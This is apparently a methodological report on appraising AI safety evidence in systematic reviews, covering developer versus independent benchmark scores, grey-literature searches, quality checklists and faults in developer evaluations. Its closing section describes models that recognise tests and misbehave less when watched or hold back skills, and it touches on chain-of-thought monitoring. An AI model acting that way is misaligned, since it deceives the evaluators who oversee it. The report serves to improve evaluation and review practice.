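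An average difference near zero can hide large individual differences. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 groups with scores from more than one organisation, 52% had scores that differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the threshold does not account for sampling error. The differences may also run in either direction.

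Different test settings explain many of the gaps between developers' scores and independent ones. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had claimed 65%, and Epoch AI believed that different settings caused the gap. Epoch AI also reported that changing the harness, also called the scaffold, changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 when it used OpenAI's own coding agent, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

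Developers make their results harder to check by leaving out the test settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both developers and outside evaluators had reported scores. They found that developers had supplied none of the basic details needed to rerun the test, while outside evaluators had supplied only 17% of them.

An independent score can also be less accurate than the developer's. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the models' scores rose significantly, which showed that its earlier results had understated what the models could do. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, Epoch AI's earlier scores would have been falsely reassuring.

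Agreement between the two scores shows that the developer measured and reported that result fairly. It reveals little about why the developer chose that benchmark or what else it tested. In medicine, the standard checks seem to miss these kinds of choices.

### The direction of the bias

A drug company nearly always gains if its drug looks effective and safe. An AI developer's interests are more mixed, because the same ability can attract customers and alarm regulators. A company selling a coding model wants it to score well at finding software flaws, but has a reason to test less hard if a high score on a similar test would trigger costly safeguards. OpenAI's launch page for Astra included results from an internal cybersecurity test. The score listed for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% between versions of the page. The company told Forlini that it might restore the lower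 figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that it did not sell. The lower figure would suit a buyer, but anyone assessing the danger from the company's own staff or from theft of the model would need the higher one.

A company can gain from overstating danger. Warning that a model is too dangerous to release also makes the model seem powerful, and any strict rules that result may burden smaller rivals more than the company itself. Reviewers therefore need to work out the likely direction of the bias in each result before adjusting an estimate for it.

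Even in medicine, the direction of the sponsorship effect varies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies and found larger benefits in those without industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that a company loses money if exaggerated animal results lead it into an expensive human trial. Yet the industry-sponsored studies were, if anything, more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the drug (18 of 19, compared with 21 of the 28 others).

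### Interests outside the companies

Outside researchers have interests too. Academics need publishable findings, and a paper that exposes a fault in a famous model is easier to publish than one that confirms the developer's figures. Campaign groups attract attention and donations with alarming results. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, had several authors who worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Chatbot Arena and had complained to its organisers that its model appeared too rarely. The researchers disclosed this. Strauss and colleagues belonged to the AI Disclosures Project, and their paper ends by calling for more disclosure. Neither fact refutes the findings, but a reviewer who discounts a developer's report because of the developer's interests should also consider the interests behind these papers.

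Evaluators may also depend on the companies they evaluate. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch was still free to publish its own results, and it later published the o3 score that was less than half of OpenAI's. It also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, so that it could test the company's models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen.

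## Searching for unreviewed reports and deciding which to admit

Reviewers can search for journal articles in databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, and anyone who reruns the search will get nearly the same list. Most developer reports appear only on company websites, where pages move, change without notice or disappear, so a search for them is harder to repeat. Reviewers of AI research have also differed widely in how they decide which of the reports they find to include.

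### A search that others can check

When they write up a search, reviewers can follow PRISMA 2020, a 27-item checklist for the whole review, and PRISMA-S, a 16-item checklist for the search alone. In *PRISMA-S*, Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) ask reviewers to list every website they searched, with its address, and to state whether they used the site's own search box or an engine such as Google. Reviewers should also copy their search terms exactly as they ran them, date each search and justify any limits. If they asked manufacturers for unpublished data, they should say whom they asked and what they received.

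The simplest way to find developer reports is to search a fixed list of sites written into the protocol. A review of advanced chat models might list the research, safety and news pages of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the main Chinese developers, along with those of evaluators such as METR, Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Setting the list in advance stops reviewers from looking harder at the companies they distrust. Browsing everything a site published between two dates is safer than searching for keywords, because one company may write "sabotage" where another writes "unintended actions".

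Targeted searches like this can find reports that general ones miss. Severn and Mierzwinski-Urban, in a guide to grey literature for health researchers, describe a team that found only one extra eligible study through Google and Google Scholar. It then searched the websites of selected health departments and statistical agencies and found four more peer-reviewed papers and four good government reports. In another case, a targeted search of organisations' websites took 9 to 11 hours, much less time than the rest of a systematic review takes.

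A Google search is also hard to repeat because the results depend on the user's location and search history and on what is currently popular. A private browsing window reduces the effect of search history. Google shows at most 1,000 results, and reviewers who plan to read only the first 100 should say so in the protocol.

Severn and Mierzwinski-Urban list five things to record for each website: its name, its address, the date, the search terms, and the number of results found or screened. For developer reports, reviewers also need at least a saved copy and the exact version of the model. A company can edit its page later, as OpenAI did with the GPT-6 Astra scores, and one name can cover different models, as with o3.

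The write-up includes a flow diagram showing how many items the reviewers found, excluded and kept. Rethlefsen and Page (2022), in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, explain that the diagram has separate columns for databases and for websites and organisations. They want reviewers to count everything screened, whereas many used to count only what they kept. If reviewers read 300 company posts and kept 12, readers can see from both numbers how much depended on the reviewers' judgement. The diagram also has a box for reports that reviewers could not obtain, for instance because a link was dead or an email went unanswered. But no search can find a test that a company never made public, and reviewers can only estimate the effect of such gaps statistically.

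### Counting each experiment once

Developers often publish the same experiment several times. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a study, which is the investigation, from a report, which is any document about it, so one study can have many reports.

In the earlier example, a model answered 17 of 68 dangerous requests with its filter off and 9 of 64 with it on. Suppose the company announces this result in a blog post, repeats it in a system card, posts a preprint and then publishes a conference paper. A reviewer who searches widely will find all four.

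The preprint and the conference paper are easy to match. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of how AI evaluations can mislead, looked for duplicates first by DOI (a permanent code that publishers assign to a document), then by the number that a preprint server or conference site gives a paper, and then by title, first author and year. A blog post or a section of a system card often has a different title, no named author and neither kind of identifier, so reviewers have to compare the contents. If the model version, the dates and all four counts agree, the documents almost certainly describe one experiment.

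The reviewers then give the experiment a single entry and list all four reports under it.

| Report | What it might add to the entry |
|---|---|
| Blog post | Date of the first announcement, examples of answers |
| System card | Exact model version, how often the filter blocked harmless requests |
| Preprint | Full list of prompts, test settings |
| Conference paper | Corrections made during peer review |

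Ulurmak and Kurban kept the most complete version they could verify and preferred the peer-reviewed one. This is sensible for the main result, but reviewers should still read the other versions, because a journal article can omit an outcome that the preprint reported, as happened in a few of the COVID-19 trials. If the conference paper doesn't report how many harmless requests the filter blocked, reviewers can take that figure from the system card. If two versions give different figures, reviewers should record both and ask the company which is right.

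Counting the experiment four times would make chance look much less important. One copy gives a difference of 0.109 with a standard error of 0.068. Four copies, treated as separate studies, would have a pooled standard error of

0.068 / √4 = 0.034.

The 95% confidence interval would narrow from (−0.02, 0.24) to (0.04, 0.18). It would no longer include zero, so the filter would appear to work even though no new data had been added.

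Reviewers can also merge results that should stay separate. Reuel and colleagues found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" when building *Evaluation Cards*, and mapped these to one identifier. Without that step, one model's results would be scattered across several entries. But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, and someone who writes "gpt-4" may have tested another version. Results with similar model names belong together only if the other details match.

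Even after merging, a system card may contain dozens of results for one model, and these are not independent. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, found that 57% of meta-analyses, which pool results from several studies, included more than one estimate per study. The two most common pooling methods assume that estimates are independent. Reviewers can take one result per study, chosen by a rule set in advance, or use a method that accounts for the dependence between results.

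### What medicine lost by leaving grey literature out

McAuley, Pham and colleagues (2000), in *Does the inclusion of grey literature influence estimates of intervention effectiveness*, examined 41 medical meta-analyses that included both published and grey trials. They compared the trials' odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an event with a treatment divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Published trials showed effects 15% larger than grey trials on average (ratio of odds ratios 1.15, 95% interval 1.04 to 1.28). Without conference abstracts, the gap grew to 33% (ratio 1.33, 95% interval 1.10 to 1.60), so the other kinds of grey literature differed most from journal articles. McAuley and colleagues estimated that excluding grey literature exaggerated a treatment's effect by 12% on average.

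A Cochrane review, *Grey literature in meta-analyses of randomized trials of health care interventions* (Hopewell, McDonald and colleagues, 2007), found a smaller difference. All five studies it included found larger effects in published trials than in grey literature, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The reviewers could combine only three of the five, which gave a gap of 9% (ratio 1.09, interval 1.03 to 1.16).

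Later work suggested that the choice seldom matters much. In *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017) gathered seven research projects covering 187 meta-analyses. In most, leaving out grey or unpublished data changed the pooled result little or not at all. In the largest project, by Egger and colleagues, 72% of 60 meta-analyses changed by less than 5%, but the changes ranged from a 28% decrease in benefit to a 24% increase. When Hart and colleagues added unpublished data from the US drug regulator to published meta-analyses, the estimated effect fell in 46% of them and rose in another 46%. Schmucker and colleagues concluded that reviewers cannot tell beforehand whether such data will change their answer.

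Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues (2017), in *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, examined 129 Cochrane reviews, mostly about infections and child development. Of these, 124 had searched for unpublished studies, but only eight included any, and unpublished studies made up just 15 of the 780 studies in the sample. Removing them made a negligible difference in four reviews and moved the estimate by 23% to 57% in three others, though none of the three gained or lost statistical significance. The eighth review, on influenza drugs, had only unpublished data in its main analysis, so removing them left no data to analyse. They concluded that unpublished studies may matter where there are few studies or where the published ones come from people with a questionable interest in the result.

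Both of those conditions are common in AI safety. The small average effect in medicine also depends on how little grey literature there was. If grey studies carry a share w of the total weight, and published studies give an estimate larger by d, then removing the grey ones raises the pooled estimate by

w × d.

If d is 15%, a 2% share raises the estimate by 0.3%, and a 75% share raises it by about 11%. The 11% figure is a more realistic guide to how much the choice could matter on questions where developers hold most of the data.

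Adding unreviewed reports may also shift estimates in a different direction in AI safety than in medicine. Medicine's grey literature includes regulators' files and trials that nobody wrote up, which tend to be less flattering than journal articles, so adding grey trials to reviews usually made a drug look worse. Companies choose to publish system cards, so adding those to a review could make a safeguard look better than it is. The medical results are a good reason to search for unreviewed evidence, but they do not show that including developers' reports makes an estimate more accurate.

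### How three AI reviews chose

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers. The review behind *Evaluation Cards* admitted reports from institutions but not blog posts. Ulurmak and Kurban kept system cards separate from their main evidence.

| | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Reuel and colleagues | Ulurmak and Kurban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks and remedies in AI safety research | Advice on evaluating AI | Weaknesses of AI evaluations |
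| Main database searches | November 2023 | June 2025 | Up to July 2026 |
| Records screened | 2,783 | 748 | 2,207 |
| Works included | 383 | 52 | 373 |
| Preprints | Only through citations | Yes | Yes |
| Unreviewed reports by organisations | Not sought | Yes, but no blog posts | Kept separate |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, then followed citations from 11 influential papers to find important preprints. Anyone with access to the databases can rerun most of that search, and most of the included papers had passed peer review. But they acknowledged missing work by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, many preprints, and discussions on forums such as LessWrong. Of eight types of risk, the most common in their sample was noisy or unusual data, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour, such as an AI agent resisting correction. Research on undesirable behaviour is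 often published outside journals, so the sample probably understates how much of it exists.

Reuel and colleagues searched Google Scholar, arXiv and an AI search tool, and asked experts for suggestions. All 27 of the experts' suggestions passed the first screening, compared with 42 of 612 papers from arXiv. The final 52 sources included guidance from the European Commission, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation RAND, which a search limited to journals would probably have missed. The reviewers recognised that asking experts could favour well-known work.

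They also excluded six items, including blog posts, because they were not research papers, but kept a report by the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded. Selecting documents by format can therefore admit reports from interested parties while excluding independent ones. This did little harm in a review that collected advice. In a review of test results, the same rule would exclude METR's assessments of Anthropic, which appeared on METR's blog and are some of the best outside evidence available.

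Ulurmak and Kurban tracked 24 pieces of grey literature separately and kept 11 as background on recent models and governance. They treated a system card as good evidence of how a company said it had run its tests, but not as independent evidence that one model was safer than another. This let them cover current models without adding developers' claims to the number of studies. However, their main evidence could include preprints, so a company's experiment could count as a primary study if the company posted it as a preprint but not if it appeared only in a system card, even though the company's interest is the same in both. They also listed independent screening by a second person as a future improvement, although Cochrane expects it from the start.

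### Exclude, admit equally or analyse separately

Excluding unreviewed reports is the easiest policy to apply and to repeat. It saves time and keeps out some weak work. Wu and colleagues raise the newer argument that AI could produce large numbers of fake studies. But exclusion also removes the evidence that only developers hold.

The argument for admitting all reports equally is that a lack of peer review does not make a result wrong. McAuley and colleagues recommended including every report that meets criteria set in advance, whether published or grey. For example, *Searching for studies*, a guide for Campbell reviews, which cover social policy, describes a review of a therapy for troubled young people in which the largest and most rigorous experiment had not appeared in any journal or book. Some reviewers also require a minimum score on a quality checklist. But in medicine, the standard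 checks failed to explain the more favourable results of company-sponsored studies, so a biased report could pass them and be given full weight.

Developers' reports may also dominate the calculation, because companies can afford large tests. Suppose independent studies find that a filter cuts dangerous answers by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 5, and developers' reports give 30 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The developers' figure gets four times the weight:

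(1 × 20 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 28.

The 95% interval around the pooled figure runs from about 24 to 32 and leaves out the independent estimate altogether.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by including everything that meets their criteria and reporting separate results for independent studies, for developers' reports and for both together. Readers can then see that the 28 comes mostly from the companies, and that the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 5.6, so chance could explain it. Schmucker and colleagues recommend this comparison, called a sensitivity analysis, whenever reviewers include grey or unpublished data. It takes more work than the other policies, but it is the best default for AI safety reviews because it keeps the developers' evidence and shows how much the answer depends on it.

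The reviewers should group the studies by who produced them rather than by where they appeared. A company's conference paper belongs with its system cards, and METR's blog posts belong with the outside assessments, with a note on METR's access to the company. Studies by mixed teams can form their own group, or the reviewers can run the calculation twice, counting those studies first as company studies and then as outside assessments.

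Some questions will have no independent studies to compare, as with Anthropic's count of incidents in its own logs. Reviewers should then report the company's figure alone and state that nobody outside the company has measured the same thing. If they left the figure out and wrote that there was no evidence, readers might wrongly conclude that nobody had looked.

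## Checklists for appraising a single unreviewed report

Reviewers who include an unreviewed report have to decide how far to trust it, and many use a checklist. Two general checklists for grey literature are AACODS, which originated in a medical library, and a longer one from software engineering. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is a good test of both.

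### AACODS

Jessica Tyndall of the Flinders University Medical Library wrote the AACODS checklist in 2010, according to Charles Sturt University's *Grey Literature* guide. The letters stand for its six headings, each with questions that a reviewer answers with "yes", "no" or "?". There is no score. The table condenses the questions from Oxford Health's *AACODS Checklist* (2024), a copy of Tyndall's form, and adds the answers a generous reviewer might give for the Opus 4.6 card.

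| Heading | Questions | Opus 4.6 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the organisation reputable and an authority in the field? Is an individual author qualified, experienced, published and cited? Is there a detailed reference list? | Yes |
| Accuracy | Does the work have a clear aim and method, and keep to them? Did it have peer review or a reputable editor? Do credible sources support it? Is it representative of the field, or a valid counterbalance? Is data collection explicit and appropriate? Does it represent any original source fairly? | Mostly yes; no for journal peer review; "?" for data collection, since outsiders cannot see all the internal records |
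| Coverage | Does the work clearly state its limits? | Yes |
| Objectivity | Is the author's standpoint clear? Does the presentation seem balanced? | Yes |
| Date | Does the work have a clear date, or a good reason for lacking one? Does it cite key contemporary material? | Yes |
| Significance | Is the work meaningful and useful? Does it add context or something unique? Does it strengthen or refute a position? Would the field be poorer without it? Is it typical of the field? Does it have impact? | Yes |

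The card does very well, but two of the "yes" answers are less reassuring than they look. Tyndall's first question on objectivity is whether the author's standpoint is clear, and a company meets that test by naming itself as the author. The card also gets credit under significance for adding something unique, but some of its evidence is unique because only Anthropic has the records, so nobody else can check it.

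AACODS is weakest at appraising the tests a report relies on. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and its case relied on a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and found a missing response that Anthropic had counted as a "no". In AACODS, all of these faults come under a single question about data collection, out of about 30 questions. A reviewer can answer it with "?" and carry on, because the form has no rule for how a "?" should affect the verdict.

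Tyndall intended reviewers to use AACODS alongside other tools. A note at the top of the form tells them to appraise unpublished studies and trials with the same tools as published ones. AACODS helps a reviewer judge a document, but a system card contains dozens of studies, which need those other tools as well.

### The Garousi checklist

In *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) drew on AACODS, other schemes and their own experience to write a 20-question checklist. It is for software engineers whose reviews mix academic papers with white papers, blogs and videos. Each question is worth up to one point, and the total is divided by 20 to give a score between 0 and 1. Doubtful answers are again scored in the Opus 4.6 card's favor below.

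| Group | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the publisher reputable? Does an individual author belong to a reputable organisation? Has the author published other work in the field? Does the author have expertise? | 3 of 4 (no individual author) |
| Methodology | Is there a clear aim? A stated method? Are there authoritative, current references? Stated limits? A specific question? A particular population or case? | 5.5 of 6 (half a point for the question, since the card covers many) |
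| Objectivity | Is the presentation balanced? Are the statements objective? Is the work free of vested interest? Do the data support the conclusions? | 2 of 4 (1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5) |
| Date | Is there a clear date? | 1 of 1 |
| Related sources | Does the work link to or discuss key sources? | 1 of 1 |
| Novelty | Does it add something unique? Does it strengthen or refute a position? | 2 of 2 |
| Impact | How many citations, links, shares, comments and views does it have, combined into one figure? | 1 of 1 |
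| Outlet | Is it a book, government report or white paper (1), a news article, annual report or video (0.5), or a blog, email or tweet (0)? | 1 of 1 (as a white paper) |
| Total | | 16.5 of 20 |

The card scores 16.5 / 20, or about 0.83. Anthropic's vested interest, the main reason to doubt the card, lowers the score by only 0.05. If a stricter reviewer gave no points for objectivity, the score would be 14.5 / 20, or about 0.73. If that reviewer also found no stated method or limits, the score would still be 0.63. Points for a famous publisher, tidy references, a date and many readers can make up for almost any weakness in the tests.

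Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources, picked at random from an earlier review about which software tests to automate. The scores ranged from 12 to 19 out of 20, so all five would have passed their example threshold of 10. All five, including a consulting firm's white paper, also got full marks for freedom from vested interest. Garousi and colleagues applied the outlet question inconsistently, putting presentations in the middle tier in the checklist and in the bottom tier in the worked example. They advised reviewers to adapt the questions to each kind of source, and acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated the guidelines empirically.

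### Scores and tiers in recent AI reviews

Recent reviews about AI have applied the example threshold as a rule. In *Generative AI for Software Architecture*, Esposito, Li and colleagues (2025) had two people score each grey source and rejected any with an average below 0.5. They also shortened the list to 15 questions. The dropped questions include those about whether a source states its method and its limits, which are probably the two most useful for a technical report.

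The rule seems to have excluded nothing. Five grey sources remained after a full reading, and four more came from following references. The final review includes all nine, among them four blog posts and a YouTube video. The separate quality check for peer-reviewed papers removed two of 39.

*A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same cut-off to 112 sources and kept 106, including many blog posts by software vendors and a Reddit thread asking which companies other users were watching. These sources may be good evidence of how people in the industry talk, which was part of what Cao and colleagues wanted to know. But when 95% of sources pass a cut-off, including that thread, passing it gives little reason to believe a safety result.

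Farrag (2026) instead ranked sources by type in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*. The review sorts 67 works on AI coding tools into four tiers: 29 peer-reviewed papers, 18 preprints, 12 structured industry reports and 8 other grey sources. Farrag credits the scheme to Garousi and colleagues, but their tiers divide grey literature into three levels and account for only one of the 20 points.

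The ranking does not match Farrag's own view of the studies. Farrag calls a randomised trial by METR the most rigorous in the literature, but it is in the second tier because it was a preprint. In that trial, 16 experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. A trial with 202 developers is in the third tier because GitHub, which sells the coding assistant under test, paid for it and ran it. But another trial of the same product, in which developers finished a small, self-contained task 55.8% faster, is in the first tier, although Farrag also describes that trial as GitHub's.

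The tiers mix where a study appeared with who had an interest in it. A company's study can move up two tiers by passing peer review, even though the company's interest remains. Both belong in a reviewer's notes, but a reviewer can't tell from either whether the task was realistic or the measurement was sound.

### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

Medical researchers used quality scores for years before Peter Jüni and colleagues tested them in 1999. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. They used each of 25 published scales to divide the trials into high and low quality, and pooled each group separately.

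The answer depended on the scale. With six of the scales, the newer heparin looked better than the standard one only in the low-quality trials, and was not significantly better in the high-quality ones. With seven others, only the high-quality trials showed a benefit. The remaining 12 scales gave similar results for both groups. In the high-quality trials, the risk ratio for a clot ranged from 0.63 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.90) with one scale to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) with another. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have recommended the newer drug using one scale and seen no good reason to prefer it using another.

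Jüni and colleagues found no significant link between the total scores and the size of the effect. They then examined three features of the trials individually and found that one mattered. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35% (interval 1% to 57%). Because that interval is wide and all the trials concerned one medical question, the 35% figure is not suitable for reuse elsewhere. The result does show how a total score can hide a fault that one of its components would reveal. Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing the relevant features separately.

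### Judging one result at a time

Jüni later helped to develop the tool that Cochrane now offers for randomised trials. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, avoid the word "quality" because it covers good habits, such as calculating the sample size in advance, that have no direct connection with bias. Reviewers who use RoB 2 pick a single numerical result and work through five ways in which it could be wrong:

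- a faulty process for assigning participants to groups
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing outcome data
- poor measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result from several possible ones

For each one, reviewers answer factual "signalling questions" with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and support the answers with quotations or reasons. An algorithm then proposes a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which they can override if they explain why. They can also record the probable direction of the bias, but should not guess.

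The overall RoB 2 rating generally follows the worst of the five domain ratings, so good ratings in other domains cannot offset a serious flaw in one. Several ratings of "some concerns" can also add up to high risk. A trial that does well in four domains and fails the fifth would average 0.8 out of 1, but RoB 2 would normally rate it as high risk.

ROBINS-I is the equivalent for studies that compare treatments without assigning them at random. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* lists seven domains. Four resemble those in RoB 2, and the other three are confounding, the selection of participants and the classification of treatments. Confounding is a common problem in developer reports. If a company tests its new model with better software than it used for the old one, the difference in scores reflects both changes. Cochrane's *Version 2 of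 the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* describes a 2025 update that added algorithms like those in RoB 2, and *ROBINS-I V2* reports that its developers expect to refine the tool further.

Anthropic's staff survey fits neither tool because it did not compare two treatments, but the same reasoning still applies. The missing response that Anthropic counted as a "no" belongs under missing data, and the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options belong under measurement. The small sample belongs in the standard error, not in a judgement of bias. A reviewer who had written down these points would have had reason to distrust the survey, but the score of 0.83 does not reflect them.

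Domain-based tools also have gaps when the author has a stake in the result. Sterne and colleagues left the source of funding out of RoB 2 because they held that it affects results only through the other domains. That is hard to reconcile with the industry bias that Lundh and colleagues could not explain by the standard checks. RoB 2 covers only the results that a report contains, so a developer could withhold an entire test without affecting the rating of the others. Cochrane's *Spotlight On Bias* mentions TACIT, a separate tool for conflicts of interest in trials, which is still in development.

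### Whether two reviewers would agree

A checklist is reliable if different people give the same source similar marks. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when nearly every source passes. Two people who each passed 106 of 112 sources at random would agree on about 90% of them, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of about zero. Esposito and colleagues reported kappas of 0.81 and 0.88 for their decisions about which grey sources were relevant. They gave no kappa for the quality scores and reported only that a third person helped settle disagreements. Cao and colleagues did the same.

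RoB 2 has had more scrutiny. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, cite studies in which even experienced reviewers often disagreed when using it, and report that misuse is common. They were introducing a simpler rival tool with six core questions, so they had a reason to stress these faults. However, Sterne and colleagues had acknowledged that the tool RoB 2 replaced was only moderately reliable.

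Wang and colleagues also tested their draft on less experienced reviewers. Four of the first five misjudged the item on whether a trial had analysed patients in their originally assigned groups. The team removed it from the core list and revised another item to cover the problem, and later testers answered the core questions correctly. Anyone who adapts a checklist for system cards could run a similar test in a few days.

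Agreement between reviewers would not make a checklist valid, though. Any two reviewers will agree that Anthropic is a well-known company and that its card has a date, but they are most likely to differ on the questions that matter most, such as whether the data support the conclusion.

### What the checklists are good for

Reviewers can use AACODS and the Garousi checklist to quickly screen out pages with no author, date or method before appraising the rest in detail. The checklists also help with consistency, because a reviewer who must answer the same questions about every company is less likely to be lenient with a favourite.

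A third use of checklists is to record what a report discloses, and for this the individual answers are more useful than the total score. A review could publish a table with a row for each report and separate columns for vested interest, stated method, stated limits and access to data. Readers could then see that a report with excellent references has no data that outsiders can check. Reviewers can take more specific columns from reporting standards written for AI. Toxicologists have similarly moved from broad Klimisch scores to the more detailed CRED criteria.

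A reviewer can then choose the few results in the report that bear on the review's question and appraise each separately. The Opus 4.6 card might provide strong evidence from a coding test that anyone can rerun and weak evidence from a judgement that depends on Anthropic's staff. A single score for the whole card would obscure that difference.

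## Judging the AI evaluations inside a developer report

AACODS and the Garousi checklist have no question about how many attempts a model got at a task, or whether the answers were in its training data. Problems with details like these can change an evaluation's result far more than a missing date or author. Whether they make the model look safer or more dangerous depends on the test, because a low score is reassuring if the test measures a dangerous skill, while a high score is reassuring if it measures good behaviour or the strength of a safeguard.

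| Fault | Measured dangerous skill | Measured behaviour or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Too good |
| Test material in the training data | Too high | Too good |
| Unreliable automatic grader | Either | Either |
| Test of an earlier version | Usually too low | Either |
| Model recognises the test | Too low, if it holds back | Too good |
| Test does not measure the named risk | Either | Either |

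### Elicitation and the version tested

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per task will record a score of 20%. Someone who can try ten times and recognise a success will get at least one with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

if the attempts are independent. A report therefore needs to disclose the number of attempts, the prompts, the tools and the computing budget. The same details matter for safeguards, because a filter that stops a tester's simple requests may not stop a persistent attacker.

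Refusals can also hide a model's skill. SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its tests, so it corrected their scores. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses 90% of the questions can't score above 10%, however capable it is. Scoring only the answered questions avoids this problem, but overstates the model's skill if the refused questions were harder. A reader needs the number of refusals to judge either score.

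Developers often begin testing before they finish training, so some results come from an earlier and usually weaker version of the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies, Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. A company that tested only an earlier version should estimate how much that version differs in ability from the released one.

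A developer report should also disclose which safeguards were on during testing. Results with safeguards apply to ordinary users, while results without safeguards apply to someone who has found a way around them. Results without safeguards are usually more worrying. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that models with safeguards sometimes score higher, perhaps because the extra training that makes a model stop refusing also damages its abilities.

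Even a test of the released version can go out of date if the developer later changes the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models already in use. They averaged 44.4% of the available points, and the top scorer, OpenAI, got only 62.2%. OpenAI also warns that its graders, datasets and policies change, so scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. To plot a trend, a reviewer should use scores from a single card for which the company retested its older models.

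### Leaked questions and unreliable graders

Many benchmark questions are on the public web, so a model may have seen them during training and be able to answer from memory. On a test of a dangerous skill, this exaggerates the danger. On a test of honesty, it can be falsely reassuring, because the model may have learned the right responses to those questions without becoming more honest elsewhere. A report should disclose how much the test and the training data overlap, how the developer measured this and, ideally, the score on questions without any overlap. The risk is higher when a benchmark reuses old material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about 40% reused data from earlier ones.

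Developers often have a language model grade written answers because experts are slow and expensive. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that these graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them higher. Rigid grading rules can also penalise correct answers, for example for using a different unit, while lenient rules reward guesses. A report should identify the grading model, describe its instructions and state how often it agreed with human experts.

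With enough detail, a reader can correct for the grader's mistakes. Let c be the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The true rate of dangerous answers is then

(reported rate − f) / (c − f).

Suppose the developer reports that its grader flagged 6% of answers as dangerous, and a check against experts shows that the grader catches 70% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The true rate is then about (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 7.2%. A correlation between the grader and the experts is not enough for this calculation, so developers should publish the counts from the check.

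### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues concluded in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases that it takes for real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the developer will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

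less than a third of the rate in real use.

Developers should therefore disclose how often a model appeared to recognise the test and how it behaved when it did not. They can search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. This works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, a property called monitorability.

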